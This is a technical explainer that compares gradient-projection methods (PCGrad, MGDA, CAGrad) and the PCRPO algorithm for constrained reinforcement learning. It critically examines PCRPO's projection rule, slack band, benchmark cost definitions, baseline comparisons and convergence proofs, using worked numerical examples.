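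Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with a standard learning algorithm called soft actor-critic. One network trained with PCGrad learned all the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70 per cent of those in a set of 50. Without PCGrad, a shared network learned fewer than half in either set. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) later reported lower success rates for PCGrad after 2 million training steps, with 72 per cent on the set of 10 and 50 per cent on the set of 50. The plain shared network reached 49 and 36 per cent, and separate networks for each task reached 90 and 74 per cent.

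### CAGrad stays close to the average

Liu and colleagues objected that MGDA and PCGrad can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, and that the starting parameters largely decide which. Their own method, CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), looks for the best worst-case gain within a limited distance of the average gradient $g_0$:

$$\max_d\ \min\big(\langle g_r,d\rangle,\langle g_c,d\rangle\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-g_0\|\le\kappa\,\|g_0\| .$$

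The setting $\kappa$, which the paper writes as $c$, fixes how far the update may move from the average. The solution adds a correction to $g_0$:

$$d=g_0+\kappa\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|},\qquad g_w=w\,g_r+(1-w)\,g_c,$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, minimises $\langle g_w,g_0\rangle+\kappa\|g_0\|\|g_w\|$. With only two objectives, this means searching over a single number, however large the network is.

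In the example, when $\kappa$ is at most 0.5, the best $w$ is zero and the correction points along the safety gradient. The update is then $(0.5-\kappa/2,\ 0.5+\kappa/2)$, which raises reward by $1-\kappa$ and lowers cost by $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa=0$ gives the plain average. At $\kappa=0.5$ the two gains are equal and the update points in MGDA's direction, and raising $\kappa$ further lengthens the update without changing its direction.

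The table compares the directions described so far, along with two that project only one of the gradients. The changes shown are first-order, per unit of step size.

| Rule | Direction | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.0 | 0 |
| Project both, then average | (0.5, 1) | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Project only the safety gradient | (1, 0.5) | +2.0 | +0.5 |
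| Project only the reward gradient | (0, 1) | 0 | −1.0 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| CAGrad, κ = 0.4 | (0.3, 0.7) | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with $\kappa<1$ converges to a stationary point of the average objective. They illustrate this on a two-parameter problem with five starting points. Plain gradient descent got stuck from two of the starting points, bouncing between the walls of a steep valley. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto set, but ended at different places on it.

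Converging to the average objective is useful in multi-task learning, where the average is often the real goal, but in a CMDP the average isn't the goal. The average of the reward and safety objectives is $\tfrac12(J_r-J_c)$, so CAGrad would end up in the same place as a fixed penalty with a constant of 1, whatever the cost limit. Liu and colleagues note that $g_0$ can be the gradient of another objective. Reward alone would be a poor choice, since the same theorem would then lead to a policy that ignores the limit. The Lagrangian gradient $g_r+\lambda g_c$ looks more promising, but it again requires a multiplier.

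### The units of reward matter

As with PID control, the scale of reward matters. Here it changes the direction of the update. Suppose we multiply every reward by three. The task is the same, but the reward gradient becomes $(6,0)$. The plain average is now $(2.5,0.5)$, which raises cost by 2. The projected average is $(1.5,2)$, which still lowers cost by 0.5, because the gain in safety doesn't depend on the length of the reward gradient.

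That protection is weaker in the many methods that fix the size of the whole update, as a trust region does, because the relevant measure is then the change per unit of distance moved. By that measure, PCGrad's reduction in cost shrinks from 0.45 to 0.20, because the longer reward gradient takes up more of the step. MGDA's direction becomes $(0.12,0.84)$, and its reduction in cost per unit of distance grows from 0.63 to 0.85. Lengthening one gradient therefore turns PCGrad's update towards that gradient, while MGDA's turns towards the shorter one.

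MGDA's bias may explain one of its worst results. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 labelled pictures, with two auxiliary tasks on unlabelled ones. The baseline reached 67 per cent accuracy. Adding PCGrad or CAGrad changed accuracy by about one percentage point, but adding MGDA cut it to 49 per cent because MGDA largely neglected the main task.

When Gu and colleagues compared PCRPO with older methods on speed-limit tasks, they standardised the advantages of reward and cost before computing the gradients. Standardising removes the effect of units, but the two gradients can still differ in length, so one can still dominate.

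### Did PCRPO change the projection rule?

When cost is near the limit and the gradients conflict, PCRPO uses $\tfrac12(g_r^++g_c^+)$, the average of both projections. Gu and colleagues present this as an improvement on Algorithm 1 of the PCGrad paper. By their account, that algorithm projects only the safety gradient, giving

$$g'=\tfrac12\big(g_r+g_c^+\big).$$

They point out that $g'$ can still conflict with the safety gradient. In the example it does, since $g'=(1,0.5)$ raises cost by 0.5.

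The criticism of $g'$ is fair but doesn't apply to PCGrad, which doesn't use $g'$. Yu and colleagues' algorithm goes through the tasks one by one and projects each task's gradient wherever it conflicts with another's, so when two tasks conflict, it projects both gradients. Their convergence proof also subtracts both components, and Liu and colleagues describe PCGrad the same way. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) also finds that, with two objectives, PCGrad is the same as the method that projects every gradient onto the set of harmless directions. PCRPO's direction is therefore the same as PCGrad's, up to a factor of one half.

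Algorithm 1 handles angles below 90 degrees by combining the gradients unchanged, as PCRPO does, although Gu and colleagues also write that it does not consider these angles. PCRPO adds a rule for when to combine the gradients, based on a slack band around the cost limit. Their experiment in which PCRPO beat "gradient surgery" compared it with the one-sided rule, so it is not evidence that PCRPO's projection improves on PCGrad's.

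A method that projects only one gradient should project the reward gradient. The update $\tfrac12(g_r^++g_c)$ then always lowers cost, by $\tfrac12\|g_c\|^2$ to first order, though it may also lower reward. Projecting only the safety gradient always increases reward, but it also increases cost whenever the reward gradient is long enough.

### A longer update is not a better one

Gu and colleagues argue that projection handles conflicting gradients better than plain averaging because the projected average is at least as long as the plain one. They reason that this is because projection raises the weight on each gradient. In the example, the weights rise from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 1, and the length grows from 0.71 to 1.12.

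But when two vectors point in opposing directions, raising both weights can make the sum shorter, because the short vector then cancels more of the long one. Take $g_r=(10,0)$ and $g_c=(-0.9,0.436)$, about 154 degrees apart. The projected average is about $(0.95,2.18)$, with length 2.4, and the plain average is about $(4.55,0.22)$, with length 4.6, so the claimed inequality fails. Even so, the projected average raises reward by 9.5 and lowers cost by about 0.1, whereas the plain average raises cost by about 4.

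In general, the squared length of the projected update divided by that of the plain one is

$$\xi=\sin^2\theta\;\frac{\|g_r-g_c\|^2}{\|g_r+g_c\|^2},$$

which can be above or below 1. It is 2.5 in the first example and 0.27 in the second. Gu and colleagues make a similar claim about the one-sided rule, that PCRPO's update is strictly longer. The running example is already an exception, since $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,0.5)$ have the same length.

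The ratio $\xi$ also appears in Yu and colleagues' paper, where it has the opposite implication. They give conditions under which one PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary step would. The gradients must conflict strongly and differ enough in length, the loss must curve sharply, and the step size must be large. The curvature condition can hold only if $\xi$ is below 1, meaning the projected update is shorter than the ordinary one. This makes sense because a long step on a sharply curved surface overshoots.

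The step size or trust region usually decides how far the policy moves, so the methods should be compared by direction. For the same distance moved, the plain average gives the largest combined gain, 1.41 in the running example against 1.34 for the projected average. Projection reduces the combined gain slightly so that both objectives improve.

Yu and colleagues tested the effects of PCGrad's changes to gradient direction and length separately. One variant used PCGrad's direction with the ordinary gradient's length, and the other used PCGrad's length with the ordinary gradient's direction. Both did worse than full PCGrad on Meta-World, and the second did much worse.

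### Noise biases the projection

All these formulas assume exact gradients, but a reinforcement-learning agent has only noisy estimates. The agent uses the same estimates to decide whether to project, so averaging many projected updates does not give roughly the correct update, even though averaging many gradient estimates gives roughly the correct gradient.

Suppose the true reward and safety gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which don't conflict, but the safety gradient estimated from a batch is either $(-1,1)$ or $(1,1)$ with equal probability. In the first case the estimated gradients conflict, so the agent projects them and gets the update $(0.5,1)$. In the second it takes the plain average, $(1.5,0.5)$. The mean of these updates is $(1,0.75)$, while exact gradients would give $(1,0.5)$, so noise alone raises the second component by half.

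Gu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimating the long-run reward and cost of each action more accurately before combining the gradients. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) aims to reduce a similar bias in MGDA. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) gives better convergence rates for MGDA with noisy gradients, using a proof that an AI system found.

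## How does PCRPO combine projection with a soft cost limit?

PCRPO (projection constraint-soft-rectified policy optimization) uses both the current cost, which alone determines which gradient CRPO follows, and the gradients themselves, which are all that gradient projection depends on. When the cost is far from the limit, PCRPO follows a single gradient, as CRPO does. Near the limit, it follows both gradients and projects them if they conflict. Gu and colleagues published the method in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2024.

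### The slack band

PCRPO replaces CRPO's single threshold with a slack band, a range of costs from $b+h^-$ to $b+h^+$, where $h^-$ is zero or negative and $h^+$ is zero or positive. Each iteration begins by running the current policy and using the data to train two value functions, one for reward and one for cost. The cost function $Q_c(s,a)$ predicts the discounted cost that follows action $a$ in state $s$. After each observed step, PCRPO adjusts it with learning rate $\ell$:

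$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\ell\,\big[c(s,a)+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a')-Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

This moves the prediction towards the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next state and action. The reward function learns in the same way. These predictions supply the two gradients, and the estimated cost of the policy, $\hat J_c$, determines the update direction $d$:

$$d=\begin{cases} g_c & \text{if }\hat J_c>b+h^+,\\[2pt] \tfrac12(g_r^++g_c^+) & \text{if }\hat J_c\text{ is in the band and }\langle g_r,g_c\rangle<0,\\[2pt] \tfrac12(g_r+g_c) & \text{if }\hat J_c\text{ is in the band and }\langle g_r,g_c\rangle\ge0,\\[2pt] g_r & \text{if }\hat J_c<b+h^-. \end{cases}$$

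Setting both slacks to zero gives CRPO's rule with no tolerance.

Gu and colleagues tested PCRPO on a task called SafetyWalker, which rewards a two-legged robot for forward speed. The cost is the robot's effort, measured as the sum of its squared motor commands. The cost limit is 40, with a slack of 5 on each side, so the band runs from 35 to 45.

The table shows one update in each zone, using the gradients from the previous section, $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$. The row without conflict uses $g_c=(1,1)$ instead. The changes are first-order estimates per unit of distance moved.

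| Estimated cost | Gradients | Direction | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | Conflict | (−1, 1) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 43 | Conflict | (0.5, 1) | +0.89 | −0.45 |
| 37 | No conflict | (1.5, 0.5) | +1.90 | −1.26 |
| 30 | Conflict | (2, 0) | +2.00 | +1.00 |

At a cost of 52, PCRPO reduces the walker's effort even though this slows it down. At 43, the cost is still over the limit of 40, but PCRPO optimizes for lower effort and higher speed together. At 37, the cost is under the limit, and PCRPO still lowers it because 37 is inside the band. It optimizes for speed alone only when the cost is below 35.

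PCRPO chooses the zone using an estimate of the average episode cost, and the band is narrow compared with the likely error in that estimate. Gu and colleagues collected 16,000 steps per iteration in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, enough for 16 full-length episodes. If the cost of an episode had a standard deviation of 20, the average over 16 episodes would have a standard error of 5, which is as large as the slack. The estimated cost of a policy with a true cost of 40 would then fall outside the band in about a third of iterations.

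### The trust region fixes the length of the step

PCRPO limits how far each update can change the policy's action probabilities, as CPO does. If $H$ is the matrix that measures this change and $\delta$ is the cap, the longest allowed step along $d$ is

$$x=\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{d^\top H d}}\;d .$$

The length of $d$ cancels out of this formula, so doubling $d$ leaves the step unchanged. Projection makes $d$ very short when the gradients are almost opposite, but a trust-region method that takes the longest allowed step scales it up to that length.

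Progress per step still shrinks as the angle between the gradients grows. For two gradients of equal length at an angle $\varphi$, with $H$ the identity, a projected step lowers cost by $\cos(\varphi/2)$ times as much as a pure cost step of the same length. This is 71 per cent at 90 degrees and 9 per cent at 170 degrees.

Gu and colleagues combine natural gradients, $n_r=H^{-1}g_r$ and $n_c=H^{-1}g_c$. A natural gradient is the direction that improves an objective fastest for a given change in action probabilities. A step along $n_r$ changes cost by $-\langle g_c,n_r\rangle$, so the two objectives conflict when $\langle g_c,n_r\rangle$ is negative. However, the projection formulas Gu and colleagues use rely on the ordinary inner product $\langle n_c,n_r\rangle$, which can have the opposite sign.

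For example, take $g_r=(9,3)$, $g_c=(-2,1)$ and a matrix $H$ with 1 and 1/3 on its diagonal. The natural gradients are $n_r=(9,9)$ and $n_c=(-2,3)$. Their ordinary inner product is $+9$, so PCRPO detects no conflict and takes the plain average, $(3.5,6)$. But their inner product weighted by $H$, which equals $\langle g_c,n_r\rangle$, is $-9$, and the plain average raises cost by 1 per unit of step size. Projecting with the weighted inner product would instead lower cost by about 3.1 while keeping 97 per cent of the gain in reward. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) uses this weighted inner product for the same reason in a method for several constraints.

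### How the band reduces switching

The toy walker used to illustrate CRPO's back-and-forth can also illustrate what the band changes. A reward step raised the walker's reward by 0.10 and its cost by 0.05, and a cost step lowered both by 0.05. With the same gradients and step size, a projected step raises reward by 0.025 and lowers cost by 0.0125. This example assumes that the band extends 0.05 on either side of the limit, and it omits the trust region so that the numbers match the earlier table.

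| Iteration | Cost relative to limit | Step taken | Total reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0600 | Reward | 0.100 |
| 2 | −0.0100 | Both, projected | 0.125 |
| 3 | −0.0225 | Both, projected | 0.150 |
| 4 | −0.0350 | Both, projected | 0.175 |
| 5 | −0.0475 | Both, projected | 0.200 |
| 6 | −0.0600 | Reward | 0.300 |
| 7 | −0.0100 | Both, projected | 0.325 |

Over seven iterations, CRPO gains 0.25 in reward and repeatedly exceeds the cost limit, while PCRPO gains 0.325 and never exceeds it. PCRPO also switches between two kinds of step, reward steps and joint steps, but neither lowers the reward. CPO's step along the limit would gain 0.05 each time, more than PCRPO's average of 0.04 over a full cycle, because CPO doesn't use part of its step to lower a cost that is already acceptable.

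The band helps only if it is wide enough for a typical reward step from below to land inside it. If it extends only 0.02 on either side of the cost limit, a reward step from just below the band carries the walker past the top. PCRPO must then take a cost step, which returns the walker to where it was. From the third iteration on, it alternates between reward and cost steps exactly as CRPO does.

### The slack shrinks, but not to zero

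A wide band helps early in training, when the policy changes quickly, but it also allows more cost above the limit. Gu and colleagues therefore offer a version in which the slack shrinks. Over $T$ iterations, the pseudo-code updates each slack by

$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{h}{T}.$$

PCRPO's rule removes a fraction $1/T$ of the remaining slack at each iteration, so after $T$ iterations the slack is $(1-1/T)^T$ of its starting value. With the 500 iterations used on the paper's own benchmark, that is about 37 per cent, although the paper describes the slack as gradually decreasing to zero. A slack of 5 would fall to 3.0 halfway through training and 1.8 at the end, so SafetyWalker's band would narrow from 35–45 to about 38–42. Subtracting $h_0/T$ at each iteration, where $h_0$ is the starting slack, would bring it to zero.

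Leaving the band slightly open may be useful, because if it closes completely while the updates stay the same size, PCRPO becomes CRPO again and the switching returns.

### Two versions of the one-sided band

Gu and colleagues also describe bands that extend on only one side of the limit, but their main text and pseudo-code give opposite instructions for them.

| Slack | Rule in the main text | Rule in the pseudo-code |
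|---|---|---|
| $h^+=\infty$, $h^-=0$ | Over the limit, lower cost only; under it, combine both gradients | Over the limit, combine both gradients; under it, raise reward only |
| $h^+=0$, $h^-=-\infty$ | Over the limit, combine both gradients; under it, raise reward only | Over the limit, lower cost only; under it, combine both gradients |

The pseudo-code agrees with the definition of the band. If $h^+$ is infinite and $h^-$ is zero, the band contains every cost above the limit, and PCRPO should combine the gradients there. In its ablation experiments, which compare versions of the method, the paper calls this setting PCRPO-2SR and describes it as mainly optimizing reward "while slightly ensuring safety". This description supports the same reading, because it fits a rule that never takes a pure cost step, but not one that takes a pure cost step whenever the policy is over the limit.

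Anyone implementing the method from the main text would therefore get the reverse of the intended behaviour. The difference is large for a policy that starts far over the limit. Under the pseudo-code, PCRPO-2SR can reduce the cost only with projected steps, which make little progress when the gradients are almost opposite.

### What counts as unsafe in Safety-MuJoCo?

Gu and colleagues built a benchmark, Safety-MuJoCo, on the physics simulator MuJoCo. The cost formulas for its eight tasks are narrower than their description of the benchmark, which includes both speed limits and the robot's health, such as whether it falls or bends its joints too far.

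| Tasks | What adds to the cost |
|---|---|
| Walker, Ant, Reacher, Pusher | Squared motor commands |
| Humanoid Standup | Motor commands and forces on the body |
| Hopper, Humanoid | Squared motor commands, plus 1 when the robot is in an unhealthy state |
| Half Cheetah | Distance from a target height |

None of the formulas contains a speed limit, and only Hopper and Humanoid have a cost for poor health. In four of the tasks the cost is only effort, which Gu and colleagues interpret as energy use. The walker described at the start had a small effort penalty in its reward, whereas SafetyWalker takes effort out of the reward and limits it separately.

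These tasks still test the algorithm, because speed and effort conflict and the mathematics is the same whatever the cost measures. They are a weaker test of whether it prevents harm, since a walker that falls over gently and lies still would have a very low cost on SafetyWalker. Effort also varies smoothly with the motor commands, so almost any small change to the policy changes the cost. Collisions are rarer and more abrupt, which makes their gradient harder to estimate.

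The main comparison with CRPO covers two tasks, SafetyWalker and Humanoid Standup. In Humanoid Standup, a robot must get up from the ground and earns more reward the higher it rises. Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO did much better than CRPO on both reward and cost in both tasks, but they show the results as curves, without final scores.

On SafetyWalker, safety optimization began after 640,000 steps, or 40 of the 500 iterations (8 per cent of training). The comparison therefore shows how well PCRPO recovers from a policy trained without regard to cost, but not whether it could have kept the cost low from the beginning.

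Later in 2024, some of the same researchers compared PCRPO with ESPO, a successor that also changes how much data each update uses. Gu and colleagues report that both PCRPO and CRPO had difficulty staying safe on the Reacher task, where a robot arm must touch a target, with consistent findings on SafetyWalker. They had an interest in showing the older method's weaknesses, as the PCRPO researchers did with CRPO. Still, PCRPO did not reliably meet the cost limit, despite its advantage over CRPO.

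The ESPO paper also objects to the extra computation, since PCRPO needs two gradients whenever it combines them. But the paper's training times on Humanoid Standup imply that PCRPO took only about 3 per cent longer than CRPO for the same 8 million steps. ESPO took 76.5 per cent of CRPO's training time and 74.0 per cent of PCRPO's.

### Speed limits and the tuning of the baselines

Gu and colleagues also tested PCRPO on tasks with real speed limits, using OmniSafe, a software library of constrained-learning algorithms. The robots included a one-legged hopper and a four-legged ant. They compared PCRPO with PPO-Lagrangian, PCPO and CUP (constrained update projection), which improves reward first and then moves the policy back towards the limit.

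On the hopper, Gu and colleagues report that PCRPO earned the most reward and stayed safe, while CUP and PPO-Lagrangian had trouble meeting the cost limit. On the ant, PCRPO stayed within the limit and earned about the same reward as the best competing methods. CUP and PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit there too, while PCPO met it but earned less reward. These results are also shown as curves, without printed scores.

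Gu and colleagues argue that OmniSafe's developers had already tuned the rival methods, so the reported results may be the best those methods can achieve. This can be checked against OmniSafe's own results page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, which gives final scores after 10 million steps with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average return, with the average cost in brackets, and adds a swimming robot that Gu and colleagues also used.

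| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,262 (12.1) | 3,216 (18.3) | 2,257 (10.4) |
| Hopper | 962 (14.0) | 1,716 (7.5) | 1,551 (15.5) |
| Swimmer | 65 (28.0) | 64 (22.0) | 54 (17.3) |

All three methods have average costs well under 25 on the ant and the hopper, including the two that Gu and colleagues found unsafe. The difference in cost limits probably explains much of the disagreement. On the ant, Gu and colleagues set the limit at 0.5, which allows one speeding step in every two episodes. A Lagrangian method whose cost swings between 5 and 20 stays under a limit of 25 but always exceeds 0.5. Settings that worked for the looser limit may not be the best for one 50 times stricter.

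Going by this result, a user who runs these methods with their default settings and asks for almost no violations may well do better with PCRPO. But the result doesn't show what PPO-Lagrangian could achieve after tuning for the same limit.

PPO-Lagrangian is also erratic on the hopper. OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of 753 around its average return of 962, so a comparison based on a few runs could easily overstate or understate its performance. CUP's standard deviation on the same task is only 6.

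In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues gave every rival method a learning rate of 0.001 and stopped the rate from decaying during training. PCRPO's lead grew, and CUP and PPO-Lagrangian did poorly on the ant. Gu and colleagues present this as a test under identical settings, but such a test is fair only if the settings suit every method equally well. The change also removed some of the tuning that they had cited as an advantage for the rival methods.

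### What the ablations separate

An experiment on SafetyWalker compared four versions of the slack band, all with the same delay before safety optimization. The table shows each version's slack applied to the task's cost limit of 40.

| Version | Initial band | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| PCRPO-2SR | 40 and above | None |
| PCRPO-3SR-G | 40 to 60 | Upper edge falls |
| PCRPO-4S-F | 20 to 60 | None |
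| PCRPO-4S-G | 20 to 60 | Both edges move towards 40 |

Gu and colleagues report that all four PCRPO variants balanced reward and cost better than CRPO. With the fixed two-sided band, the cost settled at the edge of the band. With the shrinking band, it settled at the limit and the reward remained good. This supports shrinking the band, since with a limit of 40 and a fixed band from 20 to 60, a policy at the upper edge exceeds the limit by half and one at the lower edge uses only half of the allowed cost.

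Three of these versions used a slack of 20, compared with 5 in SafetyWalker's main settings, and PCRPO-2SR had no upper edge. All four beat CRPO, which suggests that the method does not need a precisely chosen slack on this task. These results don't show how performance changes between 5 and 20, or whether other tasks are as insensitive to the slack.

In another ablation, on Humanoid Standup, PCRPO did better on both reward and cost than SCRPO, the one-sided projection rule from the previous section.

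A more useful comparison would keep the slack band but replace projection with the plain average of the two gradients. The average would also soften the switching, and it wouldn't need a test for conflict. PCRPO differs from CRPO both in having the band and in projecting conflicting gradients inside it, so without this comparison, the experiments can't show how much of its advantage comes from projection.

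### Slack in place of a multiplier

PCRPO has no multiplier, which Gu and colleagues present as a practical advantage because users don't have to initialize one or tune its learning rate. Users must instead choose $h^+$ and $h^-$, decide whether they shrink, set the size of the trust region and decide when safety optimization begins. Gu and colleagues chose the slack separately for each task.

Slack is at least easier to interpret than a multiplier. It is in the same units as the cost, so a user who can tolerate 45 units of effort during training can set $h^+=5$ without knowing anything about the reward. The right multiplier depends on how much reward a unit of cost is worth, which the user usually learns only by training. But the right slack also depends on the size of the updates and the noise in the cost estimate, neither of which is known in advance.

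Lim and Yoo encountered this when they included PCRPO as a baseline. They found no official public code, so they wrote their own version and chose a slack for each benchmark. Their version did not converge reliably on tasks where a two-legged or four-legged robot had to satisfy three constraints. They suggest that the method may need further stabilization when several constraints interact and their costs differ in scale. Their implementation or choice of slack may also have contributed. Gu and colleagues' experiments used only one cost per task, so they can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

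## What do the convergence proofs establish?

Gu and colleagues state that PCRPO converges to the best possible performance, but their proof supports a much weaker claim. Lim and Yoo's version of the method did not converge reliably. A later paper with Gu as first author gives a better proof by adapting an existing one for CRPO.

### CRPO's theorem

Xu and colleagues prove that CRPO converges in problems with finitely many states and actions. The policy has one adjustable number $w(s,a)$ for each state-action pair and chooses actions by the softmax rule, which makes the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ proportional to $e^{w(s,a)}$. Updates follow the natural gradient. For this kind of policy, a reward step of size $\alpha$ multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its long-run reward $Q_r(s,a)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one:

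$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha\,Q_r(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

A cost step has the same form, with $-Q_c$ in place of $Q_r$.

After $T$ updates, CRPO returns a policy $\hat\pi$ picked at random from those that passed the cost test. Let $\pi^*$ be the best safe policy, and let $|S|$ and $|A|$ be the numbers of states and actions. With high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*)-\mathbb{E}[J_r(\hat\pi)]\le\frac{C\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T},\qquad \mathbb{E}[J_c(\hat\pi)]-b\le\frac{C'\sqrt{|S||A|}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt T}.$$

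The expectation is over the random pick, and the constants depend on the starting policy and the size of the rewards and costs. Both errors shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, so halving them takes four times as many updates. The value estimates must also improve as $T$ grows, which takes roughly $T$ evaluation steps per update. Total data therefore grows like $T^2$, so halving the errors takes about sixteen times as much data.

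The theorem guarantees a global optimum without requiring a safe starting policy, even though reward and cost are not convex functions of the parameters. But it assumes that every policy during training visits every state and action, including the unsafe ones.

### Why switching between objectives still converges

CRPO keeps changing what it optimises, so reward can fall from one update to the next and the proof can't rely on steady improvement. Xu and colleagues instead track $D_t$, the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the best safe policy and the current one. Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is never negative.

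A natural-gradient step on any objective moves a softmax policy towards every policy that does better on that objective, apart from a small error $e$. For a reward step,

$$D_t-D_{t+1}\ \ge\ \alpha\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)\big)-e .$$

CRPO takes a cost step only when the estimated cost exceeds $b+\eta$, where $\eta$ is the tolerance. The best safe policy costs at most $b$, so it does better on cost by at least about $\eta$, and a cost step reduces $D_t$ by at least $\alpha\eta-e$. Adding up all $T$ updates, of which $N_c$ are cost steps, gives

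$$\alpha\sum_{\text{reward steps}}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_t)\big)+\alpha\,\eta\,N_c\ \le\ D_0+T e .$$

The right-hand side is fixed. If more than half of the updates were cost steps, their terms alone would exceed it, so the first sum would have to be negative. Therefore, either at least half of the updates are reward steps and their average reward gap is small, or the policies that passed the test already earn at least as much reward on average as $\pi^*$, which is possible because they may exceed the limit by the tolerance. In both cases, a random pick from these policies is good enough. The rate follows because $e$ is proportional to $\alpha^2$ when the value estimates are accurate. With $\alpha$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the right-hand side stays constant as $T$ grows, and dividing it by $\alpha T$ gives a rate of $1/\sqrt T$.

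The random pick matters more for reward than for cost. Each candidate passed the cost test, so each is close to the limit or below it. The reward guarantee covers only their average, and a candidate from early in training may earn very little reward. The theorem doesn't cover the last policy from training, which most people would use.

### How large are the constants?

The constants in Xu and colleagues' appendix are large. In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The bound on the reward gap drops below 100 only after about a million updates, and below 1 only after about ten billion. For a run of 500 updates, as in PCRPO's Safety-MuJoCo experiments, the tolerance prescribed by the theorem would be about 4,000. That is forty times the highest possible total cost, so CRPO would never take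 a cost step. Xu and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.5 in their own experiments.

The theorem is useful mainly because it gives a convergence rate and shows that switching need not prevent convergence. Practitioners can't use it to determine how long to train.

A second theorem covers neural networks with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights into that layer. The errors again shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, but only down to a floor proportional to $m^{-1/8}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the width of the layer. Halving the floor therefore takes a layer 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues compare this result with an earlier one for a primal-dual method, whose constraint violation shrinks only like $1/T^{1/4}$. Until CRPO reaches its floor, these rates imply that cutting the violation to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates with CRPO and 10,000 times as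 many with the primal-dual method. The rates are upper bounds, though, so the primal-dual method may do better than its bound.

### PCRPO's proof tracks reward minus cost

Gu and colleagues give two theorems for PCRPO's joint steps, one for conflicting gradients and one for the rest. Both assume exact gradients and an objective $f$ whose gradient changes at a limited rate, with constant $L$. For any such function, a step of size $\alpha$ in direction $d$ satisfies

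$$f(\theta+\alpha d)-f(\theta)\ \ge\ \alpha\langle\nabla f,d\rangle-\tfrac{L}{2}\alpha^2\|d\|^2 .$$

The last term bounds how much curvature can reduce the first-order gain. The proof then sets $\nabla f=g_r+g_c$. Since $g_c$ is the direction that lowers cost, $f$ equals $J_r-J_c$, or reward minus cost.

In the conflict case, $d=\tfrac12(g_r^++g_c^+)$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients, the two quantities in the inequality are

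$$\langle g_r+g_c,d\rangle=\tfrac12\sin^2\!\varphi\,\big(\|g_r\|^2+\|g_c\|^2\big),\qquad \|d\|^2=\tfrac14\sin^2\!\varphi\,\|g_r-g_c\|^2 .$$

With a step size of at most $1/L$, the guaranteed gain simplifies to

$$f(\theta+\alpha d)-f(\theta)\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha\sin^2\!\varphi}{8}\big(3\|g_r\|^2+3\|g_c\|^2+2\cos\varphi\,\|g_r\|\|g_c\|\big).$$

This is positive at every angle from 90 degrees up to, but not including, 180. When the gradients don't conflict, the joint step is ordinary gradient ascent on $f$, with a guaranteed gain of $\tfrac38\alpha\|g_r+g_c\|^2$. The theorem for the conflict case also gives an upper bound on the gain that differs from the one derived in its proof, but this error doesn't affect the lower bound.

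The inequality is correct, but Gu and colleagues conclude from it that PCRPO improves at every step and reaches the optimal performance. Neither theorem includes the cost limit $b$. Reward minus cost is the objective of a fixed penalty with the constant set to 1, and its maximum can be far from the constrained optimum. In the earlier example of two walkers, the careful one speeds for 15 steps per episode, and the sprinter speeds for 915 and earns 1,800 more reward. The sprinter scores 900 points higher on reward minus cost, although it far exceeds the limit of 25 speeding steps. If the sprinter earned only 600 more reward, the careful walker would score 300 points higher, although it leaves 10 of its allowed speeding steps unused. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that treat safety as one more objective, because whether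 the result is safe depends on how the method weighs the objectives.

The theorem also doesn't cover the whole algorithm. Outside the slack band, PCRPO follows a single gradient, which can lower $f$, the reward minus the cost. With $g_r=(6,0)$ and $g_c=(-1,1)$, for example, a pure cost step lowers reward by 6 and cost by only 2 per unit of step size, so $f$ falls by 4. The step is still right for a policy far over the limit.

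Even within the band, the theorem does not guarantee that both objectives improve. To first order, a projected step raises reward and lowers cost, but over a full step curvature can reverse one of these changes while reward minus cost still rises. In the usual example, with $g_r=(2,0)$, $g_c=(-1,1)$ and $\alpha=1/L$, reward minus cost must rise by at least $0.875/L$. Cost falls by $0.5/L$ to first order, but if it curves as sharply as $L$ allows, curvature can add up to $0.625/L$, so cost may rise by $0.125/L$. A step size below $0.8/L$ prevents this rise.

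### What the inequality does imply

A policy can improve at every step without reaching the optimum, because the gains can shrink so quickly that progress stops short. Here the guaranteed gain shrinks with $\sin^2\varphi$, as PCGrad's first-order gains do, so the guarantee is weakest near an optimum at the constraint limit, where the policy is supposed to end up.

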